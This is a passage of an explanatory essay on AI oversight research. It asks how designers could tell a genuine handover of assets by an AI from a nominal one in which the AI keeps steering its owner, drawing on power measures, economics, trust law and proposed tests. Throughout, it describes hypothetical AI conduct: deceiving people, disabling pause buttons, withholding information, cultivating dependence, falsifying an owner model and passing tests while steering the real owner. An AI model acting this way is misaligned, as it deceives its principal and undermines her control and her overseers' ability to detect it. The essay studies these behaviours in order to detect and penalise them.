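The measure also rewards an AI for shortening a list of options. Suppose the owner would pick the better of two suppliers about 95% of the time, but gets confused by long lists. Heitzig and Potham's formula for the best menu size says the AI should show her 19 suppliers. If the region has 30, showing her all of them would give her 2.33 bits, while showing her 19 would give her 2.40. The formula treats the options as interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which 11 the AI leaves out. An AI whose only goal was her power would have no reason to choose them unfairly, but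 one that also had a production target could leave out the suppliers who offer to manage her stock for her.

The side effect that bears most directly on steering is that an AI might deceive people to increase their power. Heitzig and Potham illustrate it with two people who can each cooperate or hold back:

| What the two people do | Chance that each achieves their goal |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 each |
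| One cooperates, the other holds back | 1/3 for the one who cooperates, 1 for the other |
| Both hold back | 1/6 each |

Someone who expects the other person to hold back does better by cooperating, which gives a chance of 1/3 rather than 1/6. If the AI convinces both people that the other will hold back, they both cooperate and each has a chance of 3/4. If their beliefs were correct, one of them would hold back and the other would be left with 1/3. The measure for groups gives the most weight to whoever has the least power, so the AI prefers to deceive them.

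Heitzig and Potham think the better overall result might justify this, but they also suggest penalizing the gap between how people believe others behave and how they actually behave. The penalty would not apply to false beliefs about anything else, such as the price of land.

### What the 2026 version changes

In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham published a revised theory, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which derives the formula from explicit conditions. One is that a person's power should increase if she gets better at achieving a goal she could already achieve fairly easily and worse by the same amount at a harder one, which leads to a ζ above 1. Another is that power over two unrelated matters should add up, which leads to the logarithm. The conditions determine the formula's shape but not which goals to include, and the paper acknowledges that designers could distort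 the score by dividing some goals into more variants than others.

The revised theory also no longer assumes that people always expect the worst. Designers instead supply a model of how people behave, which can include how they adapt to the AI's past actions. They could describe an owner whose reliance on the AI grows every Monday. The AI still benefits from making commitments if the person thinks it might do anything it hasn't ruled out.

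This makes the measure better suited to nominal transfer, but its result then depends almost entirely on the model of the owner. Heitzig and Potham warn that flaws in training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model and lead to "wishful thinking". For the warehouse AI, the convenient model would be that the owner decides for herself.

*A Fair Objective* also suggests using human power as a limit on an AI that does tasks for a principal. Such an AI could take an action only if it expected long-term human power to stay at least as high as it is now. The limit would stop an AI from reducing its owner's power from 2 bits to 0.2. If she were the only person whose power counted, it would allow the network that left her with 4.1 bits and the AI with half of the decisions.

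The owner who wants to sell and retire would meet some resistance from an AI that valued her power. A sale is hard to reverse, so the AI would ask her to confirm it. With a human error rate of 10%, it would ask twice under the 2025 formula and once under the 2026 formula. It would then obey, because if it never did, she wouldn't have the choice to sell at all.

An owner who had forgotten how to run her network would have more trouble switching the AI off. She would have less power without its help, so an AI trying to protect her power would have a stronger reason to disable her pause button. In both versions, the AI usually leaves a pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, since destroying it would permanently reduce the person's power. In one of the 2026 calculations, a person's power is 100 with the AI's help and 90 without it, and the AI leaves the pause button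 working only if the chance that she presses it at each step is below about 1 in 11. By the same formula, if her power without the AI were only 50, the chance would have to be below about 1 in 100.

The paper's remedy for dependence is to make the AI plan for its own failure, which should give it a reason to teach the owner to run the network herself. The paper includes no experiments, so the strength of this effect is unknown. The paper still lists manipulating people's beliefs as a possible side effect.

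Both versions, like Oberman's model, do not measure changes in what the owner wants. If the AI talks her out of wanting to sell, but she would still have sold if she had wanted to, she keeps her full bit, because the formula covers every goal she might have, regardless of which one she has.

### Varying what the person wants

Research on corrigibility, an AI's openness to correction by people, has produced a measure that depends more directly on a person's values. It accompanies a definition of a corrigible AI as one that helps its principal to *freely* fix the AI's flaws. "Freely" matters because a principal could give every order herself while the AI controlled which orders she gave.

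The measure compares what happens when a person acts on her own values with what would have happened if she had acted on different ones. In simplified form,

$$\text{power}=\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[\,v(d(a_v))-v(d(a_{v'}))\,\big]$$

Here $v$ and $v'$ are two sets of values drawn at random from a fixed list, $a_v$ is the action she takes if her values are $v$, and $d(a)$ is the outcome of action $a$. The formula scores both outcomes by $v$. The difference is large if her choices follow from her values and the world responds to her choices.

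An AI might find pizza the easiest meal to provide and so get everyone to order it, including someone who prefers broccoli. She would have ordered pizza whatever her values were, so the two terms are equal and her power is zero, even though she placed the order herself and the AI delivered exactly what she ordered.

The owner of the warehouses is in nearly the same position. Suppose she is equally likely to want to sell or keep them, and that she values the outcome she wants at 100 and the other at 0. If she decides for herself, the first term is 100 and the second averages 50, so her power is 50. If the AI always recommends keeping the warehouses and she follows it 95% of the time, she always gets what she wants when she wants to keep them, but only 5% of the time when she wants to sell. The first term falls to 52.5, so her power falls to 2.5.

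The full formula counts only the effects of the person's actions. If an AI read its owner's wishes in her face and carried them out regardless of what she told it to do, her power would be zero. She would get everything she wanted, but she could not correct the AI if it misread her. A measure based only on how often she achieved her goals would not reflect this lack of control.

The list of possible values has to be fixed in advance, or the AI could raise the score by changing how likely the principal was to hold each set of values. Even then, the AI would have no reason to leave her values alone, so the proposal multiplies the gain in power by a second factor, which falls as her values move away from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. This would penalize an AI that persuades her to love her warehouses. But it would also penalize one that changed her mind by answering her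 questions about philosophy, and it would discourage an AI from protecting her from a manipulative salesman.

The subtraction creates a worse problem, because an AI can increase the difference by making the second term smaller, without doing anything for her. Suppose that whenever she orders it to keep the warehouses, the AI also does whatever would most upset an owner who had wanted to sell, and vice versa. If the unwanted outcome now scores −100 instead of 0, the second term averages 0 and her measured power doubles from 50 to 100. She gets exactly what she got before, but the AI has done great damage by the standards of values she might easily have had. The formula's author now describes the formalism as critically flawed, but its handling of the pizza case still shows that a nominal transfer lacks a connection between what the owner wants and what she does.

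### Control over the AI itself

Turner has suggested looking at the owner's control over the AI instead of her control over the world. His measure, *policy-modification corrigibility*, is the greatest amount of information that the human's policy could carry about the AI's policy at some later time $n$:

$$\max_{p(\pi_H)} I(\pi_H;\pi_{AI,n})$$

$I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one policy from knowing the other. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing the human's policy. The measure is 3 bits if the owner can set the AI to run the network in any of eight ways, and 0 if the AI ignores her settings.

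This works well for an AI that refuses to be reprogrammed, but not for an owner who follows the AI's advice. Because of the maximum, the measure includes policies that she could carry out but never would. She could set the AI to sell the warehouses, so that option counts in full, even if the AI can always talk her out of it. The measure also doesn't account for whether her influence has the effect she intended. An AI that reliably did the opposite of what she asked would score as well as an obedient one.

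In *Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms*, Carey and Everitt (2023) consider an AI that a person can tell to shut down. They require the AI to obey, but they also require the person to be *vigilant*, meaning that she gives the instruction whenever letting the AI continue would harm her. Shutting the AI down must also be safe.

Carey and Everitt guard against undue influence by requiring vigilance, which means that the owner stops the AI when she should. An AI could obey every shutdown instruction and still be out of control if it had persuaded the owner never to give one. Carey and Everitt don't need a list of forbidden messages to rule this out, because any failure to stop the AI when she should means she isn't vigilant. An owner who follows nearly all of her AI's advice can still be vigilant, as long as she would notice when the network began to ruin her.

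But someone has to decide what counts as harm to the owner, which is the kind of judgment Heitzig and Potham wanted to avoid. The condition also covers only harm. If both a large network and a small one would leave her better off than having no AI, the AI could steer her toward the large one every Monday without giving her a reason to shut it down.

### Power for one person at another's expense

The calculations so far treat the owner as if she were alone, but giving her more control can leave her neighbors or staff with less. Heitzig and Potham add up the power of everyone affected in a way that favors those with little power. In their 2025 version, a person with $W$ bits of power lowers the total by $2^{-W}$, before a further adjustment that doesn't change the order of the totals. Someone with 0 bits lowers it by 1, someone with 1 bit by ½, and someone with 10 bits by about 0.001.

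Suppose a depot's owner and manager have 1 bit each, so together they lower the total by 1. The new network then takes over the manager's only decision, leaving him with 0 bits. He now lowers the total by 1 on his own, so no gain for the owner could make up for his loss.

The same rule would also interfere with the handover. If an AI has money to divide between two people, and each person's bits grow in proportion to the money, Heitzig and Potham's measure is highest when the split is equal. An AI with this objective might sign half of the network over to someone else. Designers who want the owner to get what she asked for could count only her power, but then the measure would not protect the manager.

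In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated assistant in gridworlds it shared with more than one simulated human. When they trained it to increase only one person's empowerment, a measure of how much that person's actions control what happens around her, it could greatly reduce another person's influence and reward. Training it to increase everyone's empowerment together reduced this harm, but the person it was supposed to help received less reward.

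In the warehouse example, the owner might gain real control of the entire network while nearby shopkeepers lose the suppliers they depend on. Measured only by her control, this outcome would count as a complete success.

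## How law and economics tell nominal control from real control

To use Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power, designers need a model of how the owner would act if her goals were different. Courts and accountants rarely have such a model, so they rely on contracts, habits and payments to decide who controls a house or a company when the named owner may be a front for somebody else. Economists have studied the related question of why people with the right to decide so often leave the decision to others.

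### Why an informed subordinate ends up deciding

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company, but its top executives may dominate the board and in turn approve whatever their divisions propose. In the paper's model, this can happen without lying or flattery.

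A principal hires an agent to find a project. The candidates look identical until someone investigates them, and some are so bad that neither party would choose at random. The principal's favorite project earns her a profit of $B$. The agent's favorite gives him a private benefit of $b$, such as an easier job, and earns her $\alpha B$ on average, where $\alpha$ is at most 1 and measures how well his choice suits her. If they carry out her favorite, he gets $\beta b$ on average.

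Both of them investigate. The principal learns what every project would yield with probability $E$, and the agent with probability $e$. An informed principal picks her favorite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favorite and she accepts, because she expects $\alpha B$ from accepting and nothing from refusing. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

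$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where $g_P(E)$ is what her investigation costs her.

Suppose the warehouse AI finds its favorite plan on 90% of Mondays, the owner finds hers on 10%, and α is 0.6. If her favorite plan is worth 100, she can expect 10 from the Mondays when she finds it. Accepting the AI's proposals on the other Mondays adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 60, or about 49, which she would lose if she refused every proposal she hadn't checked. So she approves them, and the AI has real authority on 81% of Mondays even though she could overrule it on any of them.

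The owner also has less reason to learn the business as the AI's plans get better. In the model, she investigates until the cost of a little more effort equals $(1-\alpha e)B$, which is 46 here. If α rose to 0.95, that value would fall to 14.5. If the AI's plans nearly always suited her, she would therefore be badly placed to notice the ones that didn't.

The agent may prefer the principal to stay uninformed. In an extension of the model, he can make her investigation easier by telling her what he already knows. He gets $\beta b$ if she becomes informed and $b$ with probability $e$ if she doesn't, so he keeps quiet whenever $\beta$ is less than $e$. If $e$ is 0.9, an AI agent gains from informing its owner only when her favorite plan is worth more than 90% as much to the AI as its own favorite. This AI only has to withhold information, whereas Oberman's has to send messages that build reliance.

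A principal will rubber-stamp the agent's favorite project only if she expects to be no worse off with it than with no project. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one of the plausible projects would lose her money, she can refuse to sign until the agent has given her evidence that rules that project out. This works only if she can verify the evidence. The owner could insist on seeing a supplier's audited accounts, but a sales forecast that only the AI understands would not help her.

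Companies may also have good reasons to let subordinates decide. A human agent who expects his boss to overrule him puts less work into finding projects, so a boss can gain from being too busy to interfere. An AI might work just as hard whether or not it expects to be overruled, and then the owner would lose control without getting any extra effort.

There is little research on how authority shifts when companies bring in AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centered workplaces and found only 14 with direct evidence about who has the authority to decide. The paper also links the AI's superior information to formal authority, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model better information gives a subordinate real authority without formal authority.

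### Rights, habits and the person behind the company

Accountants need a test of control because a company could otherwise hide its debts in a second company that it runs but doesn't own. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 10*, the international standard on when companies must combine their accounts, applies a three-part test. The investor must have power over the other entity, its own returns must vary with how the entity performs, and it must be able to use its power to affect those returns. Power means existing rights to direct the activities that most affect the returns. These rights can come from a contract as well as from shares, and IFRS Community's guide *Consolidated Financial Statements (IFRS 10)* notes that the definition matters most when the entity isn't controlled through votes. The third part of the test separates a principal from an agent, such as a fund manager who makes all the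 decisions but for other people's benefit.

Under this test, the owner controls the warehouses because she has the rights and takes the profits. Counting the AI's reward as a return because it rises with the company's output would not distinguish this AI from one that faithfully carried out her wishes, since that AI's reward would rise too. The AI also has no right to direct anything, and gets its way because she agrees.

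Section 251 of Britain's *Companies Act 2006* defines a *shadow director* as someone whose "directions or instructions" a company's directors are accustomed to following. The person needs no shares, contract or title. If the owner is the company's only director and types in the AI's recommendations every Monday, the AI seems to fit this definition.

But a person does not become a shadow director just because the directors act on advice he or she gives in a professional capacity. Without this exception, a tax adviser whose advice a company always followed would be a shadow director. The current text, in *Part 10 A company's directors*, also exempts guidance from government ministers. Witney, in a paper on shadow directors' duties, argues that it is "quite hard" to become a shadow director, since it isn't enough for directors to seek someone's advice. The warehouse AI's recommendations look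 like professional advice whether or not it is steering her, so the exception would probably cover them even if the law treated the AI as a person.

Banks apply a broader test when they check for money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the standards for these checks, defines a *beneficial owner* as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or for whom someone carries out a transaction. This includes anyone with ultimate effective control over a company or trust, even through a chain of other companies. A bank that follows the chain behind the warehouses would stop at the owner, because she is the last human in it. The definition is meant to find people who hide behind companies, and it doesn't cover an AI that acts through a person.

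### The Pugachev trusts

Sergei Pugachev founded the Russian bank Mezhprom in 1992 and by 2008 was telling his partner he was worth $15 billion. The bank then collapsed. He fled Russia in January 2011, just after criminal investigations into the collapse began, and the bank's liquidator claimed he owed more than $1 billion. Between 2011 and 2013, he put assets worth about $95 million into five New Zealand trusts. The assets included a holiday home on the Caribbean island of St Barths and a London house that had cost £12 million.

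In a trust, a *settlor* hands assets to trustees, who must look after them for beneficiaries. Pugachev's trustees were newly formed companies run by William Patterson, the New Zealand solicitor who had drafted the trust deeds, and by associates of Pugachev, one of whom had been head of legal at the bank. On paper, Pugachev no longer owned any of the assets.

But he was one of the beneficiaries, and the deeds also made him *protector*, someone who is not a trustee but has powers over the trustees. *A and 6 others v C and 13 others* (2026), a Privy Council judgment, describes the office as rare in British trusts, though many offshore trusts have it.

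The bank and its liquidator asked the High Court in London to let them take the assets. In *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank and Another v Sergei Viktorovich Pugachev and Others* (2017), Mr Justice Birss examined the powers Pugachev held as protector. *English High Court finds settlor retained beneficial ownership* (2017), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, lists them. Pugachev could veto payments to beneficiaries, changes to the list of beneficiaries and changes to the deeds. He could also dismiss any trustee "with or without cause" and appoint another.

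He could get the house on St Barths by combining these powers, though none of them entitled him to take it. He could block payments to everyone else, then replace any trustee who refused to pay him with one who would.

A protector might need such powers to stop trustees from wasting a family's money, so Birss asked in whose interests Pugachev could use them. The deeds allowed him to benefit and didn't require him to consider the other beneficiaries. If the deeds had barred him from benefiting, the same powers might not have made him the owner. But Birss held that, even under the deeds as written, Pugachev had never given the assets away.

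Under one clause, if a court ordered Pugachev to do something against his will as protector, he would temporarily lose that role and his son Victor would take over. Pugachev could then have told the court truthfully that he had no power to hand anything to his creditors. Birss called this "an attempt to make the trust judgment proof" and refused to accept it. Armstrong's subagent similarly stops being useful to its maker in exactly the situations that the penalty measures.

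Birss gave a second ground in case he had misread the deeds. If they did restrict Pugachev's powers, he said, they were a *sham*, meaning that the parties intended to give outsiders a false impression of who had which rights. A settlor can't create a sham alone, since the trustees must share the intention or be reckless about it. Patterson testified that he had no such intention, but he had called Pugachev the "ultimate beneficial owner" in letters, and Birss found that he had simply gone along with what Pugachev wanted. According to Erskine Chambers' *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank v Pugachev & Ors* (2017), a note from the chambers of the claimants' barristers, the judge considered it a subtle kind of sham. Pugachev never completely hid his role, and could always say that he was only one beneficiary with limited powers as protector.

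Some lawyers think the ruling goes too far. Mondaq's *An offshore perspective on the true effect of Mr Pugachev's trusts* reads the deeds as a plan to house his family while he kept some say over the property, an aim it considers "both lawful and laudable". It objects that the ruling seems to make such a plan impossible in English law. A test for AI systems would face the same difficulty, because an AI that kept a password to repair the conveyors would look much like one that kept it to stay in charge.

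### Powers, obedience and benefit

The tests in the Pugachev ruling and IFRS 10 both consider the powers someone has, whether or not they have used them. On his first ground, Birss didn't need to find that Pugachev had ever dismissed a trustee. Attainable utility similarly measures what an agent could do. The section 251 test is instead based on behavior, specifically whose instructions the directors actually follow. The rules then use benefit to distinguish a controller from someone who manages property for others, such as the fund manager or a protector who can never receive anything from the trust.

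For the warehouse AI, these tests give conflicting results. The AI has no formal powers left and the profits go to the owner, which suggests that she is in control, but she follows nearly all of its advice, which suggests that the AI is. A court would expect a person who secretly ran a company for years to take some money from it. But an AI might only want the network to keep growing, which it could pursue without taking any of the profits. To apply the idea of benefit to an AI, designers would have to ask whose aims the warehouses serve, which they can't determine from the company's accounts.

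According to the principles that Birss set out, a trust that begins honestly can't become a sham later, whereas accountants must reassess control whenever the facts change. The accountants' approach suits an AI better, because an owner's reliance on it can grow for years after an honest handover.

### What the law relies on

Birss could read trust deeds and letters and watch a solicitor under cross-examination. The owner's chats with her AI would also leave a record, probably a fuller one. But if she never mentioned selling, the record wouldn't show whether the AI would have steered her away from it. Investigators could question the AI, but unlike a human witness, it wouldn't risk prison for lying.

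The law's remedies also suit the AI case poorly. The ruling allowed Pugachev's creditors to pursue the assets by declaring that they were still his. If a court found that the AI really controlled the warehouses, declaring the AI their owner would help nobody. The human owner already has every legal right to them, but she lacks the knowledge to use those rights without the AI, and a court order can't give her that knowledge.

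Agency law, which governs people who act for others, comes closer to the problem. Its standard American statement defines an agent as someone who acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law to analyze AI agents, and covers the duty of loyalty and the problem of agents who know more than their principals. Kolt warns that the usual remedies, such as monitoring and enforcement, might fail for systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. He asks, for example, how often an AI should seek consent from a user who gives it $100,000 and asks it to make $1 million by trading online. The warehouse AI seeks consent every week and gets it, so a duty to ask would not protect its owner.

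Much of the AI's influence would also be lawful. The exception for professional advice exists because companies benefit from expert advisers, and directors who follow good advice are doing their job. Lying to the owner about sales figures could be fraud if a person did it, but using accurate profit figures to discourage a sale breaks no obvious rule.

### Companies run by AIs

The legal paper *How to Count AIs* proposes the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would openly run. An A-corp could hold money and computing capacity, sign contracts and defend itself in court. Each of its actions would have legal effect only if accompanied by a digital certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could then pass limited permissions to other AIs.

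If the warehouses belonged to an A-corp, the certificate would show who could dispose of them. An AI manager that held the certificate would have both real authority and a visible legal power that a power penalty could measure. Present law tends to separate the two. *How to Count AIs* notes that Delaware, for example, requires company directors to be natural persons, so an AI running a company there would have to work through a human board that might approve whatever the AI proposed.

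The proposal also relies on the AIs' interest in their company's resources. An A-corp that harmed someone would have to pay damages, leaving less money and computing capacity for the goals of the AIs managing it, so they would have a reason to obey the law. That might deter the warehouse AI from fraud, but it would not stop the AI from talking the owner out of a sale, since nobody could sue over that.

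The certificate itself would not reveal a nominal transfer. If the owner kept it and approved every action herself, but used it each Monday for whatever the AI recommended, the register would still list every decision as hers.

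## Tests a penalty could use to tell a real transfer from a nominal one

A court can examine only what the owner and her AI actually did, but designers can also simulate what would have happened if the AI had wanted something else, if the owner had wanted something else, or if there had been no AI. They could use the results to decide when to keep penalizing an AI for assets it has signed over.

At least seven tests are possible. Two have been published in roughly this form: a penalty on joint power, which Armstrong discussed, and a method for removing an AI's incentive to influence people. The other five were devised for illustration, though some use published measures. All the figures for the warehouse network are invented.

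Choosing the weight λ is a separate problem. Overman and Bayati adjust λ while the system runs instead of fixing it in advance, and they prove bounds on how often violations occur. Their method can only limit violations that its scores detect, so designers would still need a score that rises when an AI keeps control through its owner.

### Charging for whatever the AI builds

The simplest rule penalizes the AI for the warehouses when it builds them and does not reduce the penalty when it hands them over. Designers would measure what the new network could do regardless of who controlled it, so the AI could not avoid the penalty by buying everything in the owner's name.

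A sincere handover would not benefit the AI either. In the earlier example, the AI reaches its output target with probability 0.90 if it keeps the network, and 0.86 if the owner takes over and hires a logistics manager. The penalty is 0.80λ in both cases, so the AI prefers to keep the network at every λ. If it builds nothing, its probability of success is 0.10. Building the network for a sincere handover is therefore worthwhile only while λ is below 0.95, but building and keeping it is worthwhile until λ reaches 1.

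The rule also doesn't cover control over things the AI didn't build. If the owner already has forty warehouses, the AI incurs no penalty for becoming the only adviser she trusts about them. If the AI builds a new network, it is penalized once, and its influence can then grow for years without further penalty.

An AI could get around this rule by renting capacity or by persuading the owner to commission the network herself. Designers could count anything she builds on the AI's advice as the AI's work, but then the AI would be penalized whenever she acted on its good advice.

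### Counting influence over the owner as power

Designers could instead penalize the AI for its influence over the owner. Oberman measures an adviser's power by how far its messages could change events from what would happen without it. Over a single round, this power equals the person's reliance multiplied by the largest change a message could cause if she obeyed it. It is zero if she never acts on the messages, and it equals the power of an AI that acts directly if she obeys all of them.

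Suppose the owner's reliance on the AI about warehousing is 0.95, and the AI could direct her to do something she would never do alone. The AI's power over the warehouses is then 0.95. Her refusal to collect diesel generators doesn't reduce this figure, as long as the designers estimate her reliance separately for each subject. If she hires a manager and never consults the AI again, the figure falls to zero, but the own-goal penalty would still apply. However, an honest adviser whose owner relies on it equally also has a figure of 0.95, so it receives the same penalty as a manipulator.

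Counting how often the owner agrees with an AI can misjudge the AI's influence. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) shows why by analyzing an algorithm that advises a judge and can alter its recommendations to bring about a target decision. The algorithm has full control over a case if some recommendation would lead the judge to that decision, even if the judge never does exactly what it recommends.

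For example, the owner might always order half as many trucks as the AI suggests. If it wants her to buy 20, it suggests 40. She never follows its advice, yet it gets what it wants. But if she would never buy more than 15, no recommendation could get her to buy 20. So the designers need to know the whole range of decisions the AI could get from her, and they can hardly test every manipulative message on her to find out.

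*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) uses a different measure for teams of artificial agents, defining one agent's power over another as how much it could reduce the other's reward by acting against it for one step. The agent that could lose reward applies the penalty to itself, so it gives up some reward to depend less on its partners.

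One of their games fits the warehouse case. The owner can adopt the AI's plan, which is worth 3 to her but 0 if the AI turns against her, or use her own plan, which is worth 2 either way. The AI's power over her is 3 with its plan and 0 with hers. If she subtracts λ times that power from each plan's value, she prefers her own plan once λ exceeds ⅓, giving up a third of the value of the AI's plan so that the AI has no power over her.

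This measure compares the harm that an agent's available actions would do, so an agent has no power if they would all do equal harm. By this measure, an AI that had already tied the owner to a ruinous twenty-year contract, and could no longer make it better or worse, would have no power over her through the contract. Li and Dennis also warn against calculating the penalty only from the starting situation. That calculation allows for only one failure, so an agent would stop protecting itself as soon as a partner failed. The owner, for example, would go back to trusting the AI completely just after it had misled her.

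A penalty on influence gives an AI a reason to make people distrust it. Suppose an AI controls a network of depots because the owner follows its routing advice. It could recommend absurd office furniture so that she stopped listening to it about furniture, a subject it doesn't care about. If the penalty used a single measure of her reliance on the AI across all subjects, that measure would fall even though she still trusted it about routing. If she stopped trusting it about everything, it would lose control of the network, but she would also ignore a warning that a depot roof was about to collapse.

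### Charging for joint power

A penalty on joint attainable utility measures what the AI and the owner could achieve together, so it can't detect control moving from one to the other. Once the network exists, the AI could go from making none of the decisions to all of them without changing what the pair could achieve. The measure also penalizes every useful handover.

An AI could reduce this penalty by getting rid of the owner's resources. While it builds the warehouses, it could let the leases on her old trucks expire and delete the customer records that only she uses. The AI and the owner together would then gain less on balance, but the AI's own plans would not suffer. Penalizing losses as well as gains wouldn't prevent this if the penalty covered only the net change in what the pair could do.

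The AI would also receive a smaller penalty if its owner were already rich. Suppose a large company could already collect the generators with probability 0.85, and the network would raise this to 0.90. The measured gain is 0.05, compared with 0.80 for the smaller company, so the penalty for building the same network would be one-sixteenth as large.

### Swapping the goals

A more direct test is to find out whose goals determine how the company uses the warehouses. Designers simulate the owner and the AI together and record what happens to the network. They then give the AI a different goal, leave the owner's goal as it was, and run the simulation again. After that, they restore the AI's goal and change the owner's. The two sensitivities are

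$$S_A=d\big(P(u\mid a,o),\,P(u\mid a',o)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad S_O=d\big(P(u\mid a,o),\,P(u\mid a,o')\big).$$

$P(u\mid a,o)$ is the probability of each use $u$ of the warehouses when the AI has goal $a$ and the owner has goal $o$. The replacement goals are $a'$ and $o'$. The distance $d$ between two sets of probabilities runs from 0, if they are identical, to 1, if they have no outcome in common. If there are only two possible uses, $d$ is the difference in the probability of either one.

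Suppose the company will either keep its warehouse network or sell it. At first, the AI wants the network to grow and the owner wants to keep it. The designers then give each of them, in turn, the goal of selling it.

| Case | Chance of keeping, original goals | Chance if the AI wants to sell | Chance if the owner wants to sell | Sensitivity to the AI's goal | Sensitivity to the owner's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
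| Genuine transfer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Nominal transfer | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Honest adviser | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The swap distinguishes the honest adviser from the manipulator even if the owner follows 95% of the recommendations from each. If she wants to sell, the honest adviser finds her a buyer, and its own goal has almost no effect on what it tells her. The manipulator argues against a sale whatever she wants, but would argue for one if its designers had given it the goal of selling. An owner with an honest adviser also has slightly more control than one with no adviser, because good advice helps her get what she wants.

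The designers could set the AI's penalty by multiplying the network's measured gain, 0.80, by the sensitivity to the AI's goal and by λ. The penalty would be 0.60λ for the manipulator and 0.04λ for the honest adviser. Building raises each AI's chance of reaching the output target by 0.76, from 0.10 to 0.86, so the manipulator stops building at a λ of about 1.27, while the honest adviser continues up to 19. With λ = 2, the designers would stop the manipulator and penalize the honest adviser by only 0.08. The penalties on building, influence and joint power treat the two AIs alike, so no value of λ would stop the manipulator without also stopping the honest adviser.

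The closest published idea is in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In one example, a mouse can go left or right on some ice, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it goes left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues suggest using such adaptation to test whether a system's influence is directed at a goal, but they use it to identify agents, not to decide who controls an asset.

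Their work also points to two practical difficulties. First, the mouse adapts only if it can find out that the cheese has moved. An honest adviser must also learn the owner's new goal before it can adapt, so the simulation has to let them talk before anyone makes a decision. Second, a trained system usually doesn't adapt after training, which is why Kenton and colleagues often treat the system and its training process together as the agent. To change the AI's goal, designers might have to train a second AI with a different reward, and it might differ from the first in other ways too.

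The test can also raise false alarms. If the owner has no opinion about which depot should hold the spare tires, the AI's preference will decide the matter, although she has lost nothing. If she tells the AI to run the network as it likes while she travels, the test would suggest a nominal transfer. An AI that refused to help her commit insurance fraud would also make outcomes less sensitive to her goals.

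Designers could miss steering if they varied the wrong goals. If they varied only how the owner wanted to route her goods, an AI that interferes only with a sale would pass. An AI that recognized the tests could also pass by giving simulated owners honest advice while it kept steering the real one.

### When the AI has already changed what she wants

The goal swap fails if the AI has already persuaded the owner to love her warehouses. The simulation starts with her present wishes. If the designers change her goal so that she wants to sell, she sells, so the sensitivity to her goal is high. If they instead change the AI's goal and hold hers fixed, she still keeps the warehouses, so the sensitivity to the AI's goal is low. The case looks like a genuine transfer because holding her wishes fixed removes the influence the designers are trying to detect.

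The penalty's designers could start the simulation before the principal met the AI and let her wishes change. If the AI aimed to sell, it might then persuade her to sell, and the test would detect its influence. But the designers would still have to decide whether to base the penalty on her original wishes or her present ones.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows how hard it is to choose which of a person's wishes should count. In its example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each further exposure at +100. If his wishes at each moment count, an AI that plans more than two steps ahead scores highest by converting him. If only his initial wishes count, the AI leaves him alone, but it would have kept him a believer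 if he had started as one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which wishes should count. Each either leads to undesirable influence or makes the AI so cautious that it should do nothing in many situations. They note that the same numbers can also fit a case of influence most people would welcome. If designers counted only the wishes the owner had when the network opened, the AI would have no reason to help her if she later sincerely decided to sell and retire.

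The test fails even more simply if the AI supplies the model of the owner. The AI could make the nominal transfer in the table look genuine by falsifying only two numbers. It could claim that she would keep the warehouses with probability 0.10 if she wanted to sell (the true figure is 0.85) and with probability 0.90 if the AI wanted to sell (the true figure is 0.20). A separate team could build the model instead, but if the team relied on her conversations with the AI, its data would come from a relationship that the AI had shaped.

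### Taking the AI away

Designers could also switch the AI off, in a simulation or a real drill, and see whether the owner can run the network, redirect it and sell it. This would reveal a password the AI had kept, or routing software that nobody else understood. Repeating the test every year would also show whether the owner was losing the skill to do these things.

A drill would cover a gap in Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* by exposing an owner's dependence on an AI. An AI can meet the paper's conditions, that it is obedient and its owner is vigilant, by making itself indispensable. If the company would collapse without the AI, the owner has no need to shut it down, because doing so would harm her more than leaving it running.

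The designers would have to decide how well the owner must do without the AI for the transfer to count as real. Suppose her old company earned 40 a year, and the logistics network the AI built earns 100 with the AI and 30 without it. She is worse off without the AI than if it had never built the network, which is good evidence that she depends on it. If the network earned 50 without the AI, the transfer would pass a test that required her to do at least as well as before. But a test that required 90 would fail almost any AI that was much better at logistics than its owner.

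The test's designers would also have to decide who or what may replace the AI. If the owner can start another copy, removing the first shows very little. But hardly any modern company would pass if its owner couldn't use any software or hire anyone.

The removal test can't detect steering that doesn't depend on the owner's lack of skill. An owner who knows logistics well could run the network alone but still agree to everything the AI suggests because she finds it convincing. The test could also penalize an honest adviser whose owner doesn't want to learn the business.

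An AI trying to pass the drill might teach the owner to run the network, which is what the designers want. It might instead build a smaller and simpler network that she could run without lessons. If it knew the date of the drill, it could also fill the depots and schedule the deliveries beforehand, so she would have no difficult decisions to make while the AI was off.

### Crediting a transfer only with a limit on later influence

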